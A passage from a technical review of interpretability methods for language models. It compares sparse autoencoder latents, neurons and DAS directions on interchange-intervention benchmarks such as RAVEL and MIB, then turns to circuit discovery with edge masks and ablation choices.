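Suppose the hidden vector is (0, 2) for Paris and (3, −2) for Tokyo. The model outputs "Japan" if the first coordinate is above 1 and "France" otherwise. It also outputs "Europe" if the second coordinate is above 1, "Asia" if it is below −1, and neither in between. The SAE has one latent, which rebuilds the first coordinate perfectly and replaces the second with 0.

| What the later layers receive | Vector | Country | Continent |
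|---|---|---|---|
| Original vector for Paris | (0, 2) | France | Europe |
| Bare reconstruction, no swap | (0, 0) | France | Neither |
| Latent from Tokyo, bare reconstruction | (3, 0) | Japan | Neither |
| Latent from Tokyo, error added back | (3, 2) | Japan | Europe |

With the bare reconstruction, the country swap fails the continent test, but this isn't evidence about the choice of latents, because the model had already lost the continent before the swap. With the error added back, the swap passes both tests, because the part of the vector that the SAE missed still contains "Europe". This pass is weaker evidence than it may seem, because the latent is the whole code here. We have copied everything the SAE encodes about Tokyo, and the continent still hasn't changed.

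The two procedures therefore support different conclusions. A good score with bare reconstructions shows that the SAE's features are sufficient for the tested answers, since the later layers received nothing else. A bad score could be due to the reconstruction, the latents or the mask. When researchers add the error back, a run without a swap is identical to the original model's run, so any change in the output comes from the latents they changed. They still can't conclude that the latents hold all the relevant information. The error always comes from the base, so it helps preserve answers that should stay the same but can also hinder changes that should happen.

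Several recent studies keep the error. *From Activation to Intervention* (2026), which edits features in image models, warns that decoding an edited code alone mixes the feature's effect with reconstruction errors in every dimension. Its edits can also push a latent below zero, a value no ReLU encoder returns. *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (2026) keeps the error in all its interventions. *Event-Grounded Sparse Autoencoders for Vision-Language-Action Policies* (2026) uses both procedures on models that control robots, each for a purpose it suits. It measures the SAE's quality with bare reconstructions and tests what particular features do with edits that keep the error.

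Inserting bare reconstructions at several layers causes a further problem. According to *ReSAE* (2026), each later SAE receives vectors that earlier replacements have altered, and these can drift away from the vectors it was trained on. The paper proposes subtracting the part of each vector that the previous reconstruction predicts and applying the next SAE only to the rest.

In the main text of their GPT-2 small study, Chaudhary and Geiger don't say which procedure they used. One result suggests they kept the reconstruction error. For one SAE, using the reconstruction alone at layer 1 left the model with almost no knowledge of the cities, yet country swaps in the SAE's latents still succeeded 86 percent of the time.

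Adding the error back doesn't make the latents modular. In the temperature example the error is zero, so h + W(f′ − f) is still −2 + 3 = 1.

### Different codes for one vector

If the hidden vector doesn't determine the code, the result of a swap could depend on the method that computes the code. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Strength Controls Change How Interventions Compare Across Sparse Autoencoder Codes*, tested this on sentence pairs where the correct next word is "is" for one sentence and "are" for the other. They copied a fixed group of 6 or 12 latents between the sentences, keeping the reconstruction error. They then repeated the swap with codes from a different method, which used only latents the encoder had activated and chose the activations that best rebuilt the vector. Its reconstruction error was never larger than the encoder's.

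Both sets of codes are therefore valid descriptions of the same vectors in terms of the same latents. But they assign different amounts to each latent, so a swap using one set adds a different vector to the model than a swap using the other. Part of the difference is size. To allow for this, Zhang and Liu's group rescaled the alternative swap so that the added vector either had the same total length as the encoder's version or shifted the model's whole next-token prediction by the same amount.

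They ran the main comparison on 304 new inputs to Meta's Llama-3.1-8B. With equal lengths, the two versions' effects on the logit difference between "is" and "are" differed by 0.181 on average. The encoder's version made the source's answer the likelier one in 175 cases. The alternative failed to do so in 11 of these but did so in one other case. With equal shifts in the prediction, the average difference was only 0.021, and the two versions led to the same decision on every input.

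This is fairly reassuring about the choice of code, at least for a simple grammatical contrast. Because the adjustment uses the model's output on the input being tested, Zhang, Liu and colleagues treat it as a way to diagnose the remaining disagreement, not to choose the right strength. The alternative codes also had to use the encoder's active latents, so we don't know what would happen with a different set of latents. The differences were larger when the group deliberately constructed codes whose swaps pointed away from the encoder's. They also caution that agreement with the encoder doesn't make a swap faithful to the model, since the encoder's code could be the wrong one.

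### Approximate claims

One reply to these problems is that the translation need not be exact. Geiger and colleagues treat faithfulness as a matter of degree, so a failed swap lowers the score without making the whole analysis meaningless.

The reply is sound, but the score then combines two approximations. The SAE approximates the network, and the algorithm approximates the network as the SAE represents it. Geiger and colleagues note that a chain of exact transformations is exact, but this doesn't guarantee anything about approximate ones. In the temperature example, the algorithm was right about every ordinary input and scored lower only because of the translation. A low IIA could therefore mean that the algorithm is wrong, that the mask selected the wrong latents, or that the latents don't hold the values researchers set.

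A high IIA is easier to interpret. Whether or not the latents are modular, adding W(f′ − f) to h changes the hidden vector in a definite way, and a high score shows that such changes have the effects the algorithm predicts on the tested pairs. It doesn't show that each latent took its intended value. Suppose the later layers in the temperature example output x, and the algorithm outputs f₁ − f₂. Every swap then gives the predicted answer, including the one that creates the impossible code (3, 2). Researchers can check whether the latents took their intended values by re-encoding the patched vector and comparing the result with the intended code.

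### Overlap between active latents

Another reply is that mixed codes may do little harm in practice, because most latents are inactive on any given token. Costa and Tolooshams (2026), in *Interference Beyond Geometry in Concept Extraction*, argue that the overlap between two directions matters only when both latents are active. They measure

effective interference = overlap × share of inputs where both are active × average product of their activations on those inputs

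where the overlap is the dot product of the two decoder directions. Two latents with an overlap of 0.5 that are active together on 1 percent of inputs, with an average product of 4, have an effective interference of 0.02. So do two with an overlap of only 0.05 that are active together on 40 percent of inputs, with an average product of 1.

Training can reduce the overlaps that matter most, which are those between latents that are active together. Costa and Tolooshams analyse a simple SAE that has no offsets and uses the same unit-length directions in its encoder and decoder. If its codes are nearly optimal and varied enough, latents that are active together end up at right angles. These latents then keep the values researchers give them as long as the same latents stay active. In SAEs trained on the small language model Pythia-160M, Costa and Tolooshams found that restricted designs selectively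 reduced overlap among latents that were active together. Designs with offsets or separate encoder directions left more of this overlap, and most SAEs in use have both.

However, their measure is an average over ordinary inputs, and a swap can activate latents together that are never both active on those inputs. The temperature latents have an overlap of −1 but are never both active on ordinary inputs, so their effective interference is zero. In the patched code both are active, and the pair contributes −1 × 3 × 2 = −6. Low interference on natural text is therefore good evidence that interference will be low in swaps between inputs whose latents often occur together, and weaker evidence for unusual combinations. It also helps if the mask selects rival latents together, so that a swap turns off "France" when it turns on "Japan".

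### Directions that are nearly at right angles

Miller, Draye and Schölkopf (2026), in *Superposition Without Interference?*, try to reduce overlap throughout the SAE. Under a simplified model of how hidden vectors produce outputs, they prove an upper bound on the average gap between the effect that changing one latent should have and the effect it does have. The part of the bound that comes from the change itself is proportional to

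δ² × the sum of the latent's squared overlaps with all other latents, averaged over latents

where δ is the size of the change. If the decoder directions were all at right angles, this part would be zero.

If an SAE has more latents than dimensions, the overlaps between its latents can't all be zero. The SAE used for Gemma 2 2B has 65,536 latents for 2,304-dimensional hidden vectors. An averaged version of the Welch–Rankin bound allows the typical overlap per pair to be as low as 0.02, but an average latent's squared overlaps with all the others still add up to at least 65,536/2,304 − 1, or about 27.

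However, only 20 latents are active at a time in this SAE, and the squared overlaps of one latent with 19 others sum to about 0.008 in the best case. Changing the latent by δ would then shift the other active ones by about 0.09δ in total (the square root of the sum of the squared shifts). The encoder sets most of the small values on inactive latents to zero. This estimate assumes that active latents overlap no more than typical pairs do, and the findings of Costa and Tolooshams are relevant to that assumption.

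Miller and colleagues trained the SAE further on mathematical problems, penalizing overlapping directions. They inserted it in the middle of Gemma 2 2B and fine-tuned the model around it, so that everything the later layers receive passes through the SAE. The penalty reduced the overlaps without significantly changing the model's accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems.

They then replaced latents for first names with other latents while the model solved problems. In a question about how many pages Mike writes in a year, they replaced the latent for "Mike" with one for the prefix "aqua". The model wrote about Aquaman instead but still got the correct answer of 624. They report that the penalty made such replacements more isolated.

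The adapted model runs on the reconstruction, so this design also avoids having to decide how to handle the reconstruction error. But it makes the premise about translation more plausible by changing the network to suit the autoencoder. The result shows that a language model can work well with nearly separate latents. It does not establish whether the latents of an SAE trained on the unmodified Gemma are separate in the same way.

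## Tests on concepts known in advance

Researchers know which country and continent each city is in, so they can use these facts to compare different kinds of features. They give neurons, SAE latents and learned directions the same job, such as moving Paris to Japan while leaving it in Europe, and count how often the model gives the target answers. Huang and colleagues built RAVEL for this purpose. Its usual summary is

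score = ½ × (share of answers that change as they should + share of answers that stay as they should)

The average matters because a method can easily satisfy either of its two parts alone. It can change the country by copying the whole hidden vector, or preserve the continent by copying nothing.

### Cities in GPT-2 small

Chaudhary and Geiger ran an early comparison of this kind in 2024. GPT-2 small is weak at geography, so they put five solved examples before each question and kept only cities for which the model then gave the correct country and continent. They also dropped cities whose names take more than one token. This left 40 cities, from which they made 1,600 swaps aimed at the country and 1,600 at the continent. They trained the masks on 70 percent of the swaps and tested them on 20 percent. The same cities appear in both sets, which should make the test easier.

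They tested four published SAEs. OpenAI's is a top-k SAE, and Joseph Bloom's has the standard design with an L1 penalty. The other two are end-to-end SAEs from Braun's group, one of which was also trained to preserve the hidden vectors in later layers. Differential binary masking (DBM) selected the neurons and latents, while distributed alignment search (DAS) learned its own directions. The table gives percentages for layer 1. The last column shows how many questions the model still answered correctly when it received the SAE's reconstruction without a swap. A range means the two sets of prompts gave different results.

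| Features | Country changes | Continent stays | Country score | Continent score | Correct after reconstruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DAS directions | 94 | 93 | 94 | 96 | 100 |
| OpenAI SAE | 95 | 51 | 73 | 73 | 95 |
| Neurons | 96 | 46 | 71 | 72 | 100 |
| End-to-end SAE, later layers preserved | 86 | 33 | 59 | 57 | 0–1 |
| End-to-end SAE | 84 | 24 | 54 | 52 | 35–67 |
| Bloom SAE | 49 | 36 | 43 | 45 | 47–56 |

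The DAS result shows that GPT-2 stores the two facts along separate directions, so an SAE could in principle have found them, but none of the four came close. Only OpenAI's did as well as the neurons, and the other three did much worse.

Poor reconstruction does not fully explain the low scores. At layer 5, the model still answered 61 to 84 percent of questions correctly with the end-to-end SAEs' reconstructions, but these SAEs scored only 39 to 44. At the same layer, neurons scored 72 to 73 and OpenAI's SAE scored 70.

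### What a trivial mask would score

A score of 71 looks respectable until we compare it with a mask that makes no distinction between the two facts. Suppose a country mask copies every feature, so that Paris becomes Tokyo in all respects. It is right on every country question. On continent questions, it is right only if the two cities share a continent. If s is the share of such pairs, its score is

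(1 + s)/2

A continent mask that copies nothing gets the same score. Every country answer correctly stays the same, and the continent answer is right only if the two cities are on the same continent. With s = 45 percent, both trivial masks score 72.5.

The neuron masks resemble these two extremes. The country mask, which copied most of the neurons, was right on 96 percent of country questions but only 46 percent of continent questions. The continent mask, which copied few of them, was right on 97 percent of country questions and 48 percent of continent questions. OpenAI's SAE had almost the same pattern of right and wrong answers. Chaudhary and Geiger plot the score of an empty mask but don't give its value or the share of pairs on the same continent. If that share is a little under half, neither the neurons nor the best SAE separated the two facts at all, and the difference between 71 and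 73 is not meaningful.

The number of copied features isn't enough to settle this, because DAS also copied 76 percent of its directions for the country. But a mask that copied everything could have preserved the continent 93 percent of the time only if nearly all the pairs shared a continent. The neuron results make that very unlikely.

The Bloom SAE had the lowest scores, 43 and 45. A mask that copies nothing should score at least 50, because it preserves every answer that should stay the same. Training may have found a mask that was worse than copying nothing. Using the SAE's reconstructions without adding back the reconstruction error could also have lowered the scores, although Chaudhary and Geiger probably kept the error. It is hard to tell whether the latents, the masks or the reconstructions caused the low scores.

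### A benchmark with more tasks and models

Mueller and colleagues ran a much broader comparison in 2025 as part of their benchmark MIB. The main models were Gemma-2 2B and Llama-3.1 8B, with the public SAEs from Gemma Scope and Llama Scope. They used DBM to select neurons, latents or principal components (the directions in which the hidden vectors vary most). They compared these with DAS and a baseline that copies the full vector. When they swapped latents, they kept the SAE's reconstruction error on the base input.

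Two of the tasks are multiple-choice tests. MCQA questions have their answer in the prompt, such as the colour of a box just described as brown. ARC Easy questions cover school science. The proposed algorithm first finds the position of the right option and then looks up its letter. To separate these variables, the researchers change the letters as well as the order of the options. Suppose the base has options A to D and the fourth is right, while the source has options Q to T and the second is right. The model should answer D without a swap, B (the second letter in the base) with the position from the source, and R with the letter from the source.

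The version of RAVEL in MIB covers a city's language as well as its country and continent. Half of the source prompts ask about a different attribute, and the other half are Wikipedia sentences that mention the city. Half of the base prompts ask about the attribute that the swap should change. For the other half, the answer should stay the same, so an intervention with no effect would be right at least half the time.

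For each layer, Mueller and colleagues tried a few token positions and kept the best one. The table shows interchange intervention accuracy in percent, averaged over layers. The first number in each cell is for Gemma and the second for Llama.

| Variable | DAS | Neurons | Principal components | SAE latents | Full vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MCQA: position | 77 / 77 | 63 / 66 | 52 / 53 | 51 / 58 | 44 / 46 |
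| MCQA: letter | 95 / 94 | 84 / 86 | 57 / 65 | 73 / 80 | 61 / 77 |
| ARC Easy: position | 76 / 74 | 63 / 69 | 64 / 72 | 54 / 55 | 43 / 47 |
| ARC Easy: letter | 88 / 88 | 82 / 85 | 78 / 84 | 70 / 74 | 63 / 68 |
| RAVEL: continent | 75 / 75 | 66 / 68 | 63 / 62 | 64 / 64 | 48 / 53 |
| RAVEL: country | 57 / 58 | 53 / 53 | 47 / 48 | 49 / 50 | 49 / 47 |
| RAVEL: language | 62 / 63 | 54 / 58 | 50 / 53 | 53 / 55 | 45 / 47 |
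| Addition: carry | 31 / 54 | 33 / 47 | 32 / 37 | 32 / 38 | 29 / 35 |

Neurons have a higher average than SAE latents in all 16 comparisons. The gap is 1 to 4 points on RAVEL, 6 to 12 on MCQA and 9 to 14 on ARC Easy. DAS scores well above both in every case except the carry in Gemma.

SAE latents compare better with principal components than the paper's discussion suggests. Mueller and colleagues write that, outside MCQA, SAE latents did worse than everything except the full vector. They attribute the MCQA result to a lack of data, since about 100 examples are too few to compute good principal components. But SAE latents also have the higher average in all six RAVEL comparisons, by 1 to 3 points, and RAVEL had about 30,000 training examples. The claim does hold for ARC Easy, where the latents trail by 8 to 17 points. On MCQA they lead in three of four cases. In the fourth, the answer position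 in Gemma, they score 51 against 52, a difference too small to matter, especially with only 50 test questions.

An average over layers also mixes layers that represent a variable well with layers that may not represent it at all. In their best layer, SAE latents reached 72 percent for the continent in Gemma and 59 percent for the language, one point above neurons in each case. The best layer can be misleading too, because copying the full vector scores 100 percent on the answer letter in several models, and Mueller and colleagues point out that a perfect score is guaranteed at the last token of the last layer, where the model is about to print the letter.

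For the answer position, SAEs look worse in the best-layer results than in the averages. In Gemma on MCQA, DAS reached 93 percent, neurons 84, principal components 81, the full vector 77 and SAE latents 65. The latents also fell below the full vector in the other three position tests. A mask over neurons can always match the full vector by copying every neuron, but a mask over latents isn't guaranteed to, because the base's reconstruction error stays in place whatever the mask selects. Two plausible explanations for the low scores are that the error contains part of the information about position and that the training found a poor mask.

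### The missing carry

Every method fails most clearly on the carry in two-digit addition. Mueller and colleagues describe the Gemma results as chance-level and see only faint signs of success in Llama.

In half of the pairs, the base and source are as similar as possible except for the carry, such as 17 + 75 as the base and 11 + 71 as the source. The base has a carry and its answer is 92, but without the carry the tens digit would be 1 + 7 = 8 and the answer 82. The other half of the pairs are random, and about half of those require no change to the answer. Features with no effect would therefore be right about 25 percent of the time, not far below the 29 to 33 percent in Gemma.

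The pairs built around the carry have a further weakness. The source's own answer, 11 + 71, is also 82, so a feature that holds the tens digit of the answer, or even the whole answer, passes this test as easily as a carry feature. DAS appeared to find the carry in Llama's middle layers on such pairs, but it failed completely on random pairs. According to the paper's appendix, the directions probably represent the tens digit of the output.

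The models may not use a carry at all, or they may store it in a way that no set of directions captures, such as the onion representations in small recurrent networks. Tokenization could also matter, because Llama's tokenizer encodes a two-digit number as one token and Gemma's splits it into digits. We learn little about SAEs from this task because no kind of feature passed it.

### Directions trained with a nonlinear function

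MIB remains open to new methods. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) describes a competition that used it. One team entered the part about causal variables, with two extensions of DAS. The first passes the mixture of base and source features through a tanh function, which limits every value to between −1 and 1. The second adds a small network before the tanh, but only during training.

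Both did much better than DAS on RAVEL. The simpler version raised the averages in Llama from 75 to 84 for the continent, from 58 to 70 for the country and from 63 to 72 for the language. The gains on MCQA were small, at most 4 points on average. On the carry, the simpler version scored 53 and ordinary DAS scored 54.

The simpler version did about as well without the extra network. Arad and colleagues warn that a flexible enough method could itself learn the variable instead of finding it in the model, and they ask for more controls. Even so, DAS is a reference point, not an upper limit. Its low scores for the country in MIB partly reflect the method, so they don't show that the models can't separate the country from other attributes.

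### Regions instead of global directions

An SAE uses the same set of directions for every hidden vector. Shafran, Ronen and colleagues (2026), in *From Directions to Regions*, instead divide the space of hidden vectors into regions, each with its own centre and a few directions of its own. Their method, a mixture of factor analysers, describes a vector in region k as

h ≈ μ_k + W_k z

where μ_k is the centre of the region, the columns of W_k are its local directions, and z says how far the vector lies from the centre along each of them. Training finds the centres and directions that make the collected vectors most probable. Like an SAE, the method needs no labels. If a vector lies between regions, it gets a weight for each region, and the weights add up to 1.

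Suppose one region has its centre at (10, 0) and another at (0, 10). The base (10, 1) is the first centre plus an offset of (0, 1). If the source lies in the second region and we copy only its region, we replace the first centre with the second and keep the base's offset, which gives (0, 10) + (0, 1) = (0, 11).

Shafran and colleagues used DBM to select centres and local directions on two MIB tasks. They compared their results with the published best-layer scores of the other methods. The MCQA variable in the table is the answer position.

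| Model and variable | SAE latents | Neurons | Regions | DAS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma: continent | 71.7 | 69.7 | 85.7 | 84.2 |
| Gemma: language | 58.9 | 58.0 | 64.0 | 69.7 |
| Gemma: country | 56.1 | 65.0 | 60.0 | 67.7 |
| Gemma: MCQA | 64.9 | 82.1 | 80.2 | 92.0 |
| Llama: continent | 70.6 | 78.1 | 81.6 | 81.1 |
| Llama: language | 56.8 | 63.1 | 67.3 | 69.1 |
| Llama: country | 57.6 | 60.4 | 62.8 | 64.1 |
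| Llama: MCQA | 65.6 | 75.0 | 70.5 | 91.7 |

The regions beat the SAE latents in all eight cases and the neurons in five. This is evidence that features learned without labels can do better than neurons on such tests. However, the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the geometry, because Shafran and colleagues trained the regions on MIB's training prompts and reported results on its validation set, whereas the SAEs were trained on general text. An SAE trained on the same prompts might also have done better.

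When the mask could choose only centres, the scores in Gemma stayed at 86 for the continent, 64 for the language and 59 for the country, but fell from 80 to 39 on MCQA. So facts about a city depend mostly on which region its vector is in, while the answer position depends on where the vector lies within a region.

### Categories in a newer model

Zhang and colleagues extend the test from facts about cities to the categories things belong to, such as whether Amsterdam is a city or a country. The table gives the percentages for Qwen3-8B on subjects that were not in the training data, using each method's best layer. The multi-task versions were also trained on answers that should stay the same.

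| Features | Category changes | Other facts stay | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAE latents | 47.2 | 35.2 | 41.2 |
| Neurons | 44.1 | 40.9 | 42.5 |
| Neurons, multi-task | 41.8 | 46.9 | 44.3 |
| DAS | 58.9 | 57.9 | 58.4 |
| DAS, multi-task | 52.7 | 65.8 | 59.2 |

The order is the same as in MIB, with DAS well ahead of neurons and neurons slightly ahead of SAE latents. But SAE latents and neurons both score below what an intervention that does nothing would average, which is about 50. Zhang and colleagues tested only prompts that the unmodified model had answered correctly, and they paired subjects from different categories, so doing nothing would preserve every other fact and change almost no category. On a second task, which asks what broader class a class belongs to, ordinary DAS averaged 49.6 and the multi-task version only 51.3.

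Copying these features changes the category in nearly half the cases, but it also changes most other facts, so their effect is imprecise. For SAEs, reconstruction may cause part of the damage, since the paper's formula passes only the reconstruction to the later layers. A probe chose the latents while DBM chose the neurons, so the narrow gap between them is weak evidence about which features are better.

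Most of the tests so far change one hidden vector at one layer, and another experiment points to a limit of this approach. Zhang and colleagues compared 1,024 DAS directions in one layer with 256 directions in each of four neighbouring layers. Spreading the same number of directions over four layers raised the average from about 58 to 66. Features in a single layer may do badly because the model keeps a copy of the same information in later layers, or adds it again there.

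### Reference features computed from averages

DAS sets a very high standard because it optimises its directions for the same answers that the test counts. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2025), in *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control*, compare SAEs with a simpler reference. They use sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a book to", which GPT-2 small should complete with "Mary". They describe each sentence by three attributes: the recipient's name, the repeated name, and which of the two comes first.

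A supervised dictionary contains one vector for each value of each attribute. The vector for "recipient = Mary" is

u = average activation when the recipient is Mary − average activation over all sentences

The dictionary rebuilds an activation as the overall average plus the three vectors that apply. Suppose the overall average is (1, 1), the average for Mary is (2, 1) and the average for John is (0, 1). Then the vector for Mary is (1, 0) and the vector for John is (−1, 0). To change the recipient from Mary to John, researchers subtract (1, 0) and add (−1, 0), leaving the vectors for the other attributes unchanged.

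Computing these vectors requires labels but no training on the model's answers. Makelov and colleagues check that the dictionary is a suitable standard before comparing SAEs with it. They replace activations with the dictionary's reconstructions and measure how much of the model's preference for the right name remains. They also remove the reconstruction, keeping only the average activation and the reconstruction error, to see whether the preference disappears. The same tests apply to an SAE, even if its latents don't match the dictionary's vectors one by one.

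Makelov and colleagues' results favour SAEs more than MIB's do. They found latents with a clear meaning for the task, and gated and top-k SAEs were competitive with the supervised dictionary at separating and editing the attributes. The SAEs that edited best were trained on the task's own sentences and nearly matched the dictionary. Makelov and colleagues also trained SAEs on general web text, which is closer to how researchers normally use them.

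Several differences could explain why SAEs do better here. The sentences follow a fixed pattern with three main sources of variation, and the SAEs learned from the same kind of text. The edits cover whole groups of attention heads that earlier research had linked to the task, instead of one hidden vector in the residual stream. The reference is an average, which is easier to match than directions trained on the outcome. The result is evidence that an SAE can learn separate, usable features for known concepts when its training data are narrow. The MIB results bear more directly on whether a general-purpose SAE will contain the features someone needs for a new concept.

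### Is the comparison fair to sparse autoencoders?

The comparison with DAS is arguably unfair to SAEs, because researchers train DAS on the concept being tested, while a single SAE has to cover every concept. Mueller and colleagues also say it is unsurprising that DAS does best.

This doesn't explain the results for neurons, because neurons aren't trained on the concept either, and MIB used the same method to select both neurons and latents. A larger number of directions can't explain the size of the DAS advantage either, because DAS used only 16 directions for the answer position, out of a possible 2,304 in Gemma.

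The comparison with neurons is also imperfect. Reconstruction error puts the latents at a disadvantage when the whole answer has to change. Mueller and colleagues also used the same learning rate for nearly all tasks and didn't search thoroughly for the best settings. Settings that work for neurons may work poorly for a large set of mostly inactive latents. Better settings could plausibly close the gap of 1 to 4 points on RAVEL, but the improvement would have to be larger on ARC Easy, where the gap is 9 to 14 points.

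Results also depend on the quality of the SAE. In GPT-2, OpenAI's top-k SAE scored 73 and Bloom's scored 43, so a poor result for one SAE is weak evidence against the technique. The SAEs in MIB were newer and larger, but they predate the Matryoshka designs, which are meant to reduce absorption. If an SAE has no single latent for "Europe", or has one that is inactive for Paris, a mask has to select several more specific latents to capture the concept. SAEBench, another benchmark from 2025, helps researchers choose among designs, but Mueller and colleagues note that it compares only SAEs, so a high rank there doesn't show that an SAE is better than neurons.

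The most serious objection, which Makelov and colleagues argue, is that concepts that make sense to people may not match the model's own computation. They name the tests on cities as an example. They chose their own three attributes because earlier work on GPT-2 had found that the model uses them, and other choices they tried were no more successful. The study by Zhang and colleagues also suggests that the choice of concepts matters, since swaps worked better for concrete categories such as airports and currencies than for vague ones such as "geographical feature" and "material".

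The objection is stronger when another method finds the concept. In GPT-2, DAS separated country from continent with scores of 94 and 96, so the model has directions for both, and an SAE that mixes them up has missed a distinction that is present in the model. The same is true of the answer position in Gemma and Llama, where DAS reached 84 to 93 percent in its best layers. No method found the carry, so there may have been nothing for the SAE to find.

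The tests also don't measure whether an SAE can find concepts that nobody thought to list, which may be the main reason to train one. DAS can't find such concepts because it needs a target answer for every swap, and a supervised dictionary can't because it needs a label for every sentence. An SAE could do poorly at locating where a model represents a city's country and still reveal a feature that no benchmark contains.

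## Masks that isolate a circuit of components and connections

Even a perfect set of country features would only show where one hidden vector holds the country. To find out how the information got there and how the model turns it into an answer, researchers look for a circuit. A mask can find one if it covers the model's components and the connections between them instead of the features of a single vector.

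### Nodes, edges and faithfulness

Mueller and colleagues define a circuit as a set of nodes and edges in the model's computation graph. The nodes are usually attention heads and MLPs. Because the residual stream is a running sum, each node receives the embedding plus the outputs of all earlier nodes, and each term in this sum is an edge. Removing a node changes what every later node receives from it, while cutting an edge changes this for only one of them. The number of edges grows roughly with the square of the number of nodes. In *Finding Transformer Circuits with Edge Pruning*, Bhaskar, Wettig and colleagues (2024) count 3.9 million edges in Meta's CodeLlama-13B.

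Faithfulness measures how well the circuit reproduces the model's behaviour without the rest of the network. Mueller and colleagues use the ratio

f = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(N) − m(∅))

where m is the difference between the logits of two answers. N is the full model, C is the model with only the circuit intact, and ∅ is the model with nothing intact.

Suppose the full model scores "is" 3 higher than "are" after "The manager that the parents like". In the empty circuit, every part takes its value from "The managers that the parents like", and the model scores "are" 3 higher than "is". A circuit that scores "is" 1.5 higher than "are" then has a faithfulness of (1.5 + 3)/(3 + 3) = 0.75. If a circuit leaves out parts that normally raise the score of "are" relative to "is", its score difference could rise to 6 and its faithfulness to 1.5, so higher faithfulness is not always better.

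### What replaces the missing parts

The later layers need some value for every part that researchers leave out. There are five common choices:

| Replacement | Value |
|---|---|
| Zero | 0 |
| Mean | The part's average over many inputs |
| Resampled | Its value on another input, chosen at random |
| Source input | Its value on a paired input that differs in the relevant detail |
| Learned | A constant, trained to do as little damage as possible |

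*Optimal ablation for interpretability* (Li and Janson, 2024) distinguishes two kinds of damage from ablation. Deletion removes information about the input, while spoofing adds false information, so the model treats the input as a different one or as something unlike anything in its training data. Suppose a component outputs 4 for singular subjects and 6 for plural ones, and the model prefers "are" by the amount this value exceeds 5. Replacing the value with the mean, 5, leaves the model with no preference. Replacing it with 0 makes the model prefer "is" by 5, although a real singular subject produces a preference of only 1.

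Li and Janson's method, optimal ablation, replaces a component's output with a learned constant that keeps the model's predictions as close as possible to the originals. No other replacement that ignores the input can do less damage on average, so they attribute any extra damage from such replacements to spoofing. They tested this on the names task, in which GPT-2 small completes sentences about Mary and John. For the median component, the learned constant did 33 percent as much damage as the mean, 18 percent as much as resampling and 11 percent as much as zero, so most of the importance measured by replacing components with zero may be an artefact of that method.

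A source input provides realistic values, but it leaves intact whatever the two inputs have in common. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (Gao, Rajaram and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from Python code. The model predicts whether a variable name is followed by ".add" or "+=", which depends on whether the variable is a set or a string. The paired inputs differ in the variable's type but share its name. If one part of the model copies the name to the end of the prompt, replacing its value with the one from the source input changes nothing, so the search leaves that part out of the circuit even though the model needs it. Replacing the value with its mean over ordinary code would show that the part is needed.

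The choice of data for the mean matters too. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues average over the text the model was trained on, while Li and Janson average over the prompts of the task. If a part has the same output on all of the task's prompts, replacing that output with its mean over those prompts changes nothing, so the method can't detect that the task depends on it.

### Training a mask over edges

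Masks over individual weights came before masks over edges. Louizos and colleagues used weight masks to shrink networks. Geiger and colleagues cite 2021 work by Csordás and colleagues as an early use of masks to find subnetworks that suffice for a behaviour.

Edge Pruning, the method of Bhaskar and colleagues, gives each edge a gate z between 0 and 1. Node i then receives

Σⱼ (zⱼᵢ yⱼ + (1 − zⱼᵢ) ỹⱼ)

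where yⱼ is the output of node j on the base input and ỹⱼ is its output when the full model runs on the source input. Suppose a node reads three earlier outputs, which are 2, 1 and −1 on the base and 0, 1 and 3 on the source. With gates of 1, 0 and 0.25, it receives 2 + 1 + 2 = 5. Rounding the last gate down to 0 changes this to 6, while the full model would provide 2. Cutting the second edge costs nothing, because its value is the same on both inputs.

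The gates are the hard-concrete gates of Louizos and colleagues. The loss has a term for faithfulness and two for sparsity:

loss = KL(full model, circuit) + λ₁(t − s) + λ₂(t − s)²

Here KL is the divergence between the two predictions, s is the share of edges the gates cut, and t is a target that rises during training. The method also adjusts λ₁ and λ₂ to push s towards t. At the end, it rounds each gate to 0 or 1, for example with a threshold of 0.5.

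In the earlier tests on cities, researchers trained the mask to produce the answer that a causal model predicts after a swap. Here the target is the language model's own output, so they don't need a hypothesis about what happens inside it. This search takes more memory. An ordinary transformer keeps one running sum, but Edge Pruning has to store every node's output separately because each later node may receive a different mixture.

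Bhaskar and colleagues compared Edge Pruning with two other methods on the names task, using GPT-2 small, 30 sentence templates and 200 training examples. Each method cut about 96.6 percent of the edges.

| Method | How it chooses edges | KL divergence | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACDC | Tests the removal of one edge at a time | 0.92 | 18,783 |
| Edge attribution patching | Estimates all effects from gradients | 3.47 | 21 |
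| Edge Pruning | Trains all gates together | 0.25 | 2,756 |

Only Edge Pruning did better than choosing randomly between the two names, which would give a divergence of 0.69. Its advantage was smaller on two simpler tasks. It also recovered the exact circuits of two small transformers that a program called Tracr had compiled from known code.

They then used 32 GPUs to apply the method to CodeLlama-13B on the task of evaluating expressions such as "(not False) and False". They searched for one circuit using prompts with an instruction and another using prompts with three solved examples instead. The instruction circuit has 1,041 edges and the examples circuit has 1,464, each less than 0.04 percent of the model's edges.

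| | Accuracy with instruction | Accuracy with examples |
|---|---|---|
| Full model | 82.0% | 89.3% |
| Instruction circuit | 79.3% | 74.5% |
| Examples circuit | 75.8% | 87.3% |
| The 653 edges they share | 72.5% | 68.3% |

Bhaskar and colleagues conclude that the model largely uses the same mechanism for both kinds of prompt. But the circuits match the full model less closely than their accuracies suggest. Even on the kind of prompt it was trained on, each circuit gave a different answer from the full model in about 9 or 10 percent of cases. Some of the model's wrong answers must have become right and some of its right answers wrong, and these changes largely cancel out in the accuracy.

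Li and Janson propose another way to train the gates, called Uniform Gradient Sampling (UGS). Each edge has an estimated probability θ of belonging to the circuit. In each training step, its gate is a random number between 0 and 1 with probability θ(1 − θ), and otherwise exactly 0 or 1. The chance of an intermediate value is 25 percent for θ = 0.5 and 9 percent for θ = 0.9, where the gate is fully open 85.5 percent of the time. As θ approaches 0 or 1, UGS therefore samples fewer intermediate values, which cannot occur in a circuit whose gates have been rounded.

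### Masks against attribution in MIB

The circuit track of MIB, the benchmark of Mueller and colleagues, compares methods across circuit sizes. For each method, they measure f for circuits that keep at most a share k of the edges, from 0.1 percent up to all of them. They then compute two areas:

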